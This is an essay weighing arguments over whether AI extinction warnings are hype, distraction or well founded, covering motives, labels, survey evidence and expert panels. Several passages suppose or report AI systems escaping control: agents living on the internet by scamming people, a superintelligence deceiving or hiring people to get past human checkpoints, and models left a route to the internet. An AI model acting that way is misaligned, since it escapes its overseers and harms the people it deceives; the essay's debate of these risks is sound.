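The strongest version of the motive argument works even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Companies do profit from seeming powerful. Sociologists have spent more than twenty years studying how shared excitement about an invention attracts resources and new people, according to an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for the social study of science. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, applies a similar idea to fear. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the schools of thought behind long-term AI risk receive outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The data scientist Jesse McCrosky, in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, considers the worries mostly sincere, but finds it "very self-serving" when people who want to build AI conclude that more money should go towards building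 it properly.

The mechanism is selection. Suppose AI researchers hold a wide range of opinions, and investors prefer the ones who expect AI to become enormously powerful. The companies will fill up with people who believe this, and many of them will also believe that anything so powerful could be fatal. Anyone who asks their employees will then hear the same warnings whether or not the danger is real, even if every employee is honest. That would put the companies in the first row of the table.

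Some individuals may also have warned about AI opportunistically. A commenter on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acted like someone who stressed existential risk to win support for OpenAI and played it down once safety got in the way of profit. The commenter doubts that most people who warn about AI are opportunists.

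But it isn't clear that the warnings sell the product. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The adverts show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. So when AI companies pay to persuade the public, they talk about convenience. Warnings of extinction might still impress investors, though investors also worry about regulation and public hostility. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The motive argument works only if the second reading is correct, and its supporters have mostly assumed that it is.

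### Outsiders and early warnings

Defenders of the warnings reply that people with no product to sell also give them. Alexander points out that most respondents to the 2024 survey of AI researchers were academics without company ties, and that 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype* also cites employees who made personal sacrifices by quitting, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares. Alexander says Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

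A company's motives for warning about a danger don't weaken an outsider's warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, and the company's warning doesn't change that because the company would have warned either way. An independent academic then warns, and had a 30% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the academic would warn in 30 of the 100 with real danger and 90 of the 900 without it, so the reader's estimate rises to 25%.

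Many of the people who warn have read the same books and know each other, so their warnings are not fully independent. Someone who got the worry from a colleague adds little to what the colleague already said. Outsiders can also gain grants, readers and invitations. Some outsiders with nothing to sell are doubters, and a fair count of disinterested witnesses has to include them as well as those who warn. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI's glitches calls the technology "hopelessly stupid" and complains that people in policy meetings apologise for sounding sceptical.

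The other main reply is that many of the warnings are older than the products. In October 2013, MIRI discussed its strategy at length with several people interested in AI risk. MIRI (2014) lists Dario Amodei among them as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, years before Anthropic existed. By 2017 he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, and he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which safety would be neglected. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). He said it was demonstrably false that they were a corporate publicity stunt, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

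An early date is better evidence of sincerity for some people than for others. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, which reprints the posts, notes that they predate OpenAI. But OpenAI began later that year, and Seymour points out that it was started partly out of fear of dangerous AI in the wrong hands. Altman's warning could have been an honest reason to found a company, a pitch for one, or both. A biophysicist discussing another organisation's strategy in 2013 had much less to promote than Altman did.

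People who change jobs also help test whether a warning comes from the speaker's employer. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom at about 50% soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and, Axios reported, wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. His warning stayed much the same across these moves, which counts against that explanation.

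None of this shows that the warnings are correct. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are themselves worried about AI, says that arguing about executives' schemes can't settle whether AI will kill people. Arguing about their sincerity can't settle it either. The two replies restore some of the credibility that the warnings lost because of the sales motive, and the rest has to come from evidence about AI.

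### Reassurance from people who gain by it

The bottom two rows of the table apply to people who profit from calm about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, as Alexander notes. If LeCun would say this whatever the evidence, the reader's 10% estimate of the risk shouldn't change. If he would be twice as likely to say it if AI is safe than if it is dangerous, the estimate should fall to about 5%. Running the company doesn't refute his view, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute Amodei's. A stake in an AI company could explain LeCun's calm as easily as Amodei's alarm, so a reader can't use the stake alone to decide which of them to believe.

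In a 2018 paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined reassurance from people who have an interest in giving it. Baum calls scepticism politicised when people voice it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, to keep governments from regulating. Fossil fuel interests later did the same with acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's publicity cast doubt on climate science that the company's own scientists had confirmed. This is the fourth kind of reassurance in the table, given whether or not the risk is real, so it was no evidence that the risk was small.

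Baum thought a similar campaign about superintelligence could work even better. Many of the people who understand AI best also build it, as if tobacco farmers had done the research on cancer. Doubt would also be hard to dispel, because a full safety test of a superintelligence might itself cause the catastrophe. He also described a second motive, to protect the reputation and funding of AI research. Early researchers had promised too much, and the British government's research council slashed its support after a critical report in 1973, so later researchers had reason to distance themselves from grand predictions.

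Baum did not claim that a campaign was under way. In 2018 he found no advertising drives and few personal attacks, and he judged that much of the scepticism was honest intellectual debate. A survey he cited had found that only two of 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence dismissed the risks. He also recognised that companies might instead voice concern to look responsible, much as polluters advertise themselves as environmentally friendly. He took no side on how dangerous superintelligence is. He was less careful when he compared Steven Pinker to well-known political sceptics in other fields. He admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives, and such a resemblance is poor evidence of them.

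People have forgotten Baum's caution in climate politics. An essay in Asterisk argues that after *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book on industry-funded doubt by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, activists came to treat real uncertainty as a form of denial. The economist William Nordhaus has long argued that not knowing how bad warming will be is a reason to cut emissions, yet he now faces accusations of having enabled denial. Someone who says the evidence on AI catastrophe is thin could be treated the same way.

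### Panic, alarmism and doomers

One term for explaining warnings psychologically is "technopanic," which means a burst of public fear about a new technology that goes far beyond the evidence. The media scholar Alice Marwick used the word in 2008 for the alarm over the social network MySpace, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer later extended it to other fears about the internet. Careful users apply it only after comparing the fear with the harm and finding the fear too large. If the harm hasn't had time to happen, calling the fear a technopanic is a prediction, though it sounds like a diagnosis, that the fear will prove too large.

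In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not", but why people make them. He suggests that nuclear war gave people a template for imagining catastrophe, that Americans and Europeans have lost faith in their ability to manage change, and that frightening stories get attention online. These are plausible causes of what he calls hysteria, but they would work much the same way if AI were dangerous, so they can't show that it isn't.

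Lewis's actual evidence is a list of catastrophes that never came, such as the famines and overpopulation that writers predicted in the 1960s and 1970s. These false alarms weaken each new warning, because they show that people often warn when there is no danger, but they don't turn a warning into evidence of safety. Some of his examples also fit his argument poorly. He includes a pundit's 2019 warning that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 arrived within months and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million in three years. The pundit overstated the toll, but a government that had listened would have been better prepared. Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons created a real existential risk, so at least one technology has deserved this kind of fear.

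In June 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours technology, published an article by David Moschella. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* calls the fears "alarmism" and traces them back to Frankenstein's monster, but it also lists twelve of them and answers each one. Some of the answers are reasonable, such as using better data to reduce bias, but those on the fears closest to extinction are thin. Moschella says that AI surpassing human intelligence won't happen "for a very long time, if ever". He gives no argument for this forecast, and it looks much less safe after the results of 2026. He also calls the idea of AI turning on people science fiction. Moschella says he first thought the worried experts must have seen something he hadn't. He dropped that idea for a reason that at least concerns evidence, which is that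 he heard them repeat familiar fears in interviews.

"Doomer" is a cruder label. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety community, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word a "group signifier", meaning that it mostly shows which side the person using it is on. The label also groups someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction with someone who gives 95%, although the first person thinks humanity will probably survive.

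People who worry about AI risk also explain their opponents' views this way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate "denialists", who dismiss the danger, from "skeptics", who accept some of it, and then sort the sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Like Lewis, they have decided who is wrong before they start. They promise in their introduction to reveal the critics' motivations, but later say that they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. People who criticise AI itself do the same to its enthusiasts. Carrigan, in *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’*, objects to a passage in which the writer Audrey Watters compares arguing with enthusiasts to arguing with "addicts or cultists". People who use any of these labels can treat their opponents as patients and leave their arguments unanswered.

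The bluntest example from autumn 2026 is *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), in which the technology writer Andrew Sharp says of the people in AI who warn of extinction that "some people are just crazy". He describes the field's leaders as jittery, off-putting and short of experience outside San Francisco. More usefully, he argues that people in AI amplify every bit of evidence that fits their fears, which would mean that they warn more or less regardless of the actual risk. In support, he fairly points out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. He also cites Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe as a reason to distrust Amodei, which is circular, because the dispute is about whether such estimates are reasonable.

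Sharp calls the fears unfalsifiable, but he quotes one that is fairly specific. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By September 2027 it should be much clearer whether he was right.

Sharp's essay also contains arguments that don't depend on whether people in AI are sane. Biological weapons are hard to make in practice. Launching nuclear missiles takes several people at several stages. Banks keep backup records on machines with no connection to the internet. These are real obstacles, and anyone who predicts extinction should explain how an AI would get past them. The arguments are more convincing for current systems than for a superintelligence, which might deceive or hire the people it needed.

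Apart from the word "crazy," Sharp's disagreement with the people he mocks is narrow. He is sure that some form of self-improving AI will exist soon, if it doesn't already, and can imagine agents escaping and living on the internet by scamming people for money. But he doubts that such agents will ever have malicious aims of their own, or that people will be helpless against them if they do.

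## Separating present harms from speculative dangers

A writer can also dismiss warnings of extinction while agreeing that AI is dangerous, by sorting the dangers into two groups. Harms that already have victims, such as biased decisions or deepfakes, count as real, and harms that might come later count as speculation. A writer who discusses only the first group then seems sober, because nobody can accuse them of making things up.

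Separating present harms from speculative dangers is partly good practice, because a researcher can interview people whom a biased hiring system turned down but can't interview the victims of a disaster in 2030. But the separation also mixes up whether a harm has happened, how likely it is, and how much effort it deserves. We learn little about a harm's probability from knowing that it hasn't happened yet.

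### The sorting in 2023

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in its first footnote. Within days, four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted people to worry about the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies.

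Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarised the objection in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, saying that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". This argument concerns responsibility, and it would hold whether the harms were present or future. People who describe AI as a mind that might turn on humanity can forget the company that built it. That is a fair complaint about some extinction stories, though the warnings of September 2026 were largely about what particular companies were doing.

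The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, denied that it was ignoring present harms and pointed to a web page where it listed discrimination, misinformation and several others. Such a list is easy to write, so it is weak evidence of where the institute puts its effort. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the letter cited, had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could already add to existential risk by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. That paper is hard to place in either group because it connects present AI to a possible future catastrophe.

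In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its ending, which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), contrasts "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The deletion test removes "fearmongering" and "serious", but "actual" is harder to judge because an actual risk can mean either a harm that has already happened or a danger that really exists. Extinction hasn't happened, but people disagree about whether the danger of it exists, and a reader can easily confuse the two meanings.

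According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors' reasons were that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both claims are about the effects of the talk, and could be true even if the risk were large. Price, who takes no position on the size of the risk, objects that Nature can't have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes require. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same division between present harms and speculative dangers in Scientific American, where they accused corporate labs of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

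The most careful version of this argument, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, appeared in the magazine Noema that July. Richards wrote it with three others, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They allow that a rogue superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but consider it extremely unlikely and argue only that it shouldn't be a global priority. Unlike most critics, they explain how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy each other's choice of what to worry about.

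They also claim that putting extinction first may hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention can't produce this asymmetry by itself, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their claim requires that work on present harms reduces the risk of extinction, while work on extinction does little about present harms. They have a decent example of the first, since teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots might also help against a cleverer manipulator. But they concede that research inspired by existential risk, such as efforts to detect manipulative behaviour in AI systems, is likely to have immediate benefits too.

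Their case that extinction is unlikely depends mostly on checkpoints. AI needs people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without them only if the economy were fully automated, and people could step in at every stage before that. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might get what it needs by trading on financial markets or persuading people to help. A more ordinary problem is that a checkpoint works only if someone is watching it, and knowing which ones to watch requires thinking seriously about extinction. OpenAI passed a checkpoint without noticing in 2026, when it accidentally left its models a route to the internet.

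### Marcus and Newport in 2026

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate revived the practice of sorting present harms from speculative dangers. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasts AI's "many real risks" with "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that many people at the companies believe what they say. But he objects that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, which he considers dangerous in itself. On this account, the warnings both distract from present harms and help to cause one.

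Marcus says that venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone screams that AI will kill everyone, but he gives no evidence that the warnings are the reason. Swoboda and colleagues have a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's success would have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time, and funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, after ChatGPT appeared. Marcus makes a stronger point when he asks how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting people dead to killing every one of them. That question is about the danger itself, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated answer to it.

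The computer scientist Cal Newport put the division in his title, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that many key innovations are still missing. He fears "cyber mayhem", such as the attack on Hugging Face that summer, which he blames on OpenAI's haste to pass a hacking test it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. So he thinks that a belief he considers false is already causing harm. One of his readers objected that between early 2026 and September, the best models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning benchmark, to solving it completely. That makes it harder to assert that many innovations are missing without listing them, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

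Newport wants outside intervention to stop the companies from behaving recklessly, as do many of the people whose fears he calls a fairy tale.

### The distraction argument

Most of these writers share an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. Attention, money and legislative time for AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms deserve them more.

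The conclusion is that people should talk less about extinction.

The first premise is true of any fixed budget, but the budget for AI need not be fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms. Alarm about extinction then persuades it to spend sixteen hours, five of them on extinction. Present harms now get eleven hours instead of ten, though their share of the time has fallen by nearly a third. Extinction will look like a distraction only to a critic who counts shares instead of hours. The six extra hours came from other subjects, perhaps farming or transport, so people who work on those may have a complaint, but people who work on AI bias won't.

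The second premise is therefore an empirical claim, and the best experiment on it concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

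The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on views of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

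| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
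| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects go against the distraction argument, though only one is statistically solid. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, is the largest effect in the table and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was bigger and didn't reproduce it. The 95% range for the third study's impact result, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not one of 0.42. "No consistent sign of distraction" would have been a more accurate title.

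The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as conclusive evidence that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study can't establish that, because participants saw a handful of headlines once, and months of coverage could have different effects. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation or a parliament has to choose among them. Hoes herself put the result more modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

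Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced sustained mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, warnings of extinction can't have taken much public attention away from those subjects, and people who fear extinction might do better to talk about them.

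### Money, access and laws

The strongest recent case for the second premise concerns the people who write grants and draft bills, not the public. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch, points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed a staff member with US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

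These facts show that people worried about existential risk have had money and access. To show that this worry distracted from present harms, Müller and Spielkamp would also need evidence of how the money would otherwise have been spent and what the senators would otherwise have done. A foundation that took an interest in AI because of extinction risk might otherwise have spent the $336 million on malaria or pandemics rather than on biased algorithms.

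Funders continued to support AI ethics after the risk of extinction from AI became news in spring 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found about as many purely on ethics (2,959) as purely on safety (2,874). Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but it doesn't appear to have been starved of money or research.

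The evidence on legislation is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the team isn't neutral, but anyone can look up what Newsom signed. The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

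Specific rules can also conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, which might keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands but would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and could entrench the biggest companies. Legislators should weigh these drawbacks when they consider such a rule. This objection to one kind of rule is much narrower than the claim that talking about extinction harms everyone who works on bias.

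### Whether present harms deserve more

Price calls his rule for the third premise "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity.

The rule covers when to take a danger seriously, but not what to fund first. A rough calculation helps a little with funding priorities. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, excluding people not yet born. A 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. At that lowest probability, several present harms could reasonably come first. The third premise therefore depends on the probability of extinction. Someone who thinks that probability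 is 10% could reverse the argument and call present harms the distraction.

Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes even a tiny probability decisive. The comparison works against arguments that rely on infinities, but not against Hubinger's, because 10% isn't a tiny probability and the deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss. Richards and colleagues also ask why people who believe in the risk don't stop all AI research, and suspect that most researchers would reject the idea. By 2026 some researchers, including Irving, were calling for a pause.

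Müller and Spielkamp object that the arithmetic favours whatever is easy to count, and that a person's rights shouldn't be outweighed by a large hypothetical number. Someone who holds this view can put a discriminatory police system first without estimating any probabilities. But killing people also violates their rights, so an appeal to rights doesn't obviously make extinction a lower priority.

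A better defence of the third premise is that people know how to fix many present harms. An auditor can find a fault in a system that wrongly cuts off benefits, and a court can order the agency to repair it. Marcus says the safety work funded by people who fear doom has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem. If another million pounds would achieve nothing against extinction, it should be spent elsewhere, however likely extinction is. But slow progress on a hard problem doesn't show that more work would be useless.

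### Not yet observed and unlikely

Price's main example of a neglected warning is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch. Engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, about a thousand times higher. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was only weak evidence for the managers' figure, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

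The absence of past harm is informative only after enough trials, and there have been none for superintelligence. People also can't wait until extinction has victims before treating it as a real risk. The absence of victims is therefore very weak evidence either way, though this doesn't make extinction likely. A reader has to look at indirect evidence, such as what current systems do when their developers lose control of them.

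Speculative dangers can also quickly become present harms. In 2023 Richards and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the present concerns, but treated an autonomous, networked AI beyond human control as a hypothetical future problem. The Hugging Face attack followed in summer 2026, and even Newport counts it as a real harm. A regulator who had dealt only with harms that already had victims would have had no rules ready for it.

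One such case doesn't show that other speculative dangers will follow, and the attack was nowhere near a threat to humanity. Newport sees it as typical of the worst we should expect in the near future if the companies carry on as they are, while someone more worried might see it as an early form of something larger. They agree about what happened, so this incident can't show who is right, but a series of later ones could, depending on whether they became more serious.

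### Joining the two research agendas

Several writers have replied to the distraction argument by saying that people can work on both kinds of harm, as Brauner and Chan (2023) did in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Roytburg and Miller studied how far apart the two research communities are and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

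The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is real but less stark than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used terms from both fields. The most connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still about 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between the fields.

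They make three proposals:

- Shared tests would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly at the same time.
- Joint conference tracks and workshops would require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.
- Each field would borrow the other's methods. Tools for examining the inner workings of a model, which safety researchers developed, could help auditors find the source of a bias. Ethics researchers' experience of involving affected people in design could help decide whose values an AI system should follow.

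Exchanging methods looks most promising, because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction. An auditor can use a safety researcher's tools while thinking that superintelligence is nonsense. A shared test is riskier, because if its designers average the scores for fairness and misuse, a model that is very fair but easy to misuse could look acceptable. Each part would need its own pass mark.

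Müller and Spielkamp doubt that real dialogue is possible while one side uses calculations that always put extinction first. They may be right about people whose case depends on trillions of future lives. But Hubinger warned of a danger within ten years to people who are alive now. A researcher who shares that fear can treat a biased police system as a serious harm without giving up any part of the argument.

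## How expert panels and surveys came to report little to fear

Readers who can't judge the risk of extinction for themselves often ask what the experts think, and since 2009 several panels and surveys have produced reassuring results. For each one, somebody had to pick the experts, word the question, sort the answers and write the headline. Any of these choices can change a result a great deal, whether it is reassuring or alarming, even if every expert answers honestly.

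### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them AI researchers. After months of email, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes.

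In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The subgroup that considered such an explosion treated the fear of losing control as a concern of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers, and placed it at the opposite end of a spectrum from Ray Kurzweil's utopian hopes. It suggested telling the public that an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control were unlikely, and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

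The interim report never sets out that rationale. It comes closest in comparing AI with biology in 1975, when biologists had suddenly gained new powers and had recently paused some of their research. AI's progress, by contrast, had been "relatively graceful", and AI scientists themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing. That was a decent reason to think in 2009 that an intelligence explosion wasn't close, but a much weaker reason to think that one would never happen, or that people could control it if it did.

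Some panelists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more clearly, and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. So the subgroup proposed reassuring the public about the likelihood of an explosion before anyone had done the work that might have established it. To its credit, the panel also asked for research on checking how complex systems behave. On crime, another subgroup imagined malware that learns about its victims and recommended working on defences "in advance of evidence", though it knew of no case in which anyone had built such malware.

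The word "overall" doesn't show how many panelists disagreed. One member, David McAllester, has said machines will inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, according to a newspaper article quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Horvitz (2016) later summarized the panel's findings in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that there were "differences" on superintelligence. That summary would give readers the impression of a divided profession, rather than the unworried one they would picture from the 2009 report.

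The press made the panel sound more worried than it was. On July 25, 2009, a month before the interim report, the New York Times ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panelists had found them too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. These complaints are about who gave the warnings and how they sounded. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for sorting claims by whether they come from inside a science. The first complaint was only partly true, since two founders of the field, Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, had also warned about the long-term risks.

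Selman added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. Machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of trying, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. These researchers' profession was the same and their audience much the same, so their earlier calm had depended at least partly on the evidence. But it had also depended on a poor forecast that progress would be slow. Selman noted that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks, the technology behind it.

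### The 2016 AI100 report

The AAAI panel led Horvitz to design the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that began in December 2014 and publishes a report about every five years. Four of the seven members of its first standing committee had sat on the AAAI panel, as had five of the 17 people who wrote its first report, in 2016. Because of this overlap, the 2016 report was only partly independent confirmation of the panel's 2009 report.

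The committee asked the authors to look 15 years ahead at daily life in a typical North American city. They chose eight subjects, including transport, healthcare and entertainment, and left out military uses. Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the committee and the study panel, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the authors deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. The authors wanted to provide "a balanced and sober assessment" by people at the heart of the technology.

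Few claims of calm balance are so explicit. But a position is excessively pessimistic only if it is gloomier than the evidence supports, so setting the pessimists aside required first assessing the evidence for a catastrophe. The report was a study of city life to 2030, which gave little occasion to do that. If it left out views for being too gloomy, its lack of gloom shows only that it left them out.

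In the best-known sentence of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel said it found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This was very probably true in September 2016. But "imminent" left open what might happen in thirty years, and most of the people the panel seemed to be answering were worried about the long run. Digital Trends soon weakened the qualification. Its article *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* told readers that they could all "take a breath", though it added "at least anytime soon".

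Another passage in the report went further, saying that there is "no race of superhuman robots." IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quoted this remark as an example of AI researchers claiming that superintelligence is impossible, and called the claim surprising from people whose field had long aimed at human-level machines and beyond.

The 2016 report also said that every application of AI needs years of focused research and its own careful construction. Two years later Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction. By 2026 a single model could write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, so the main technical reason for the panel's calm no longer held.

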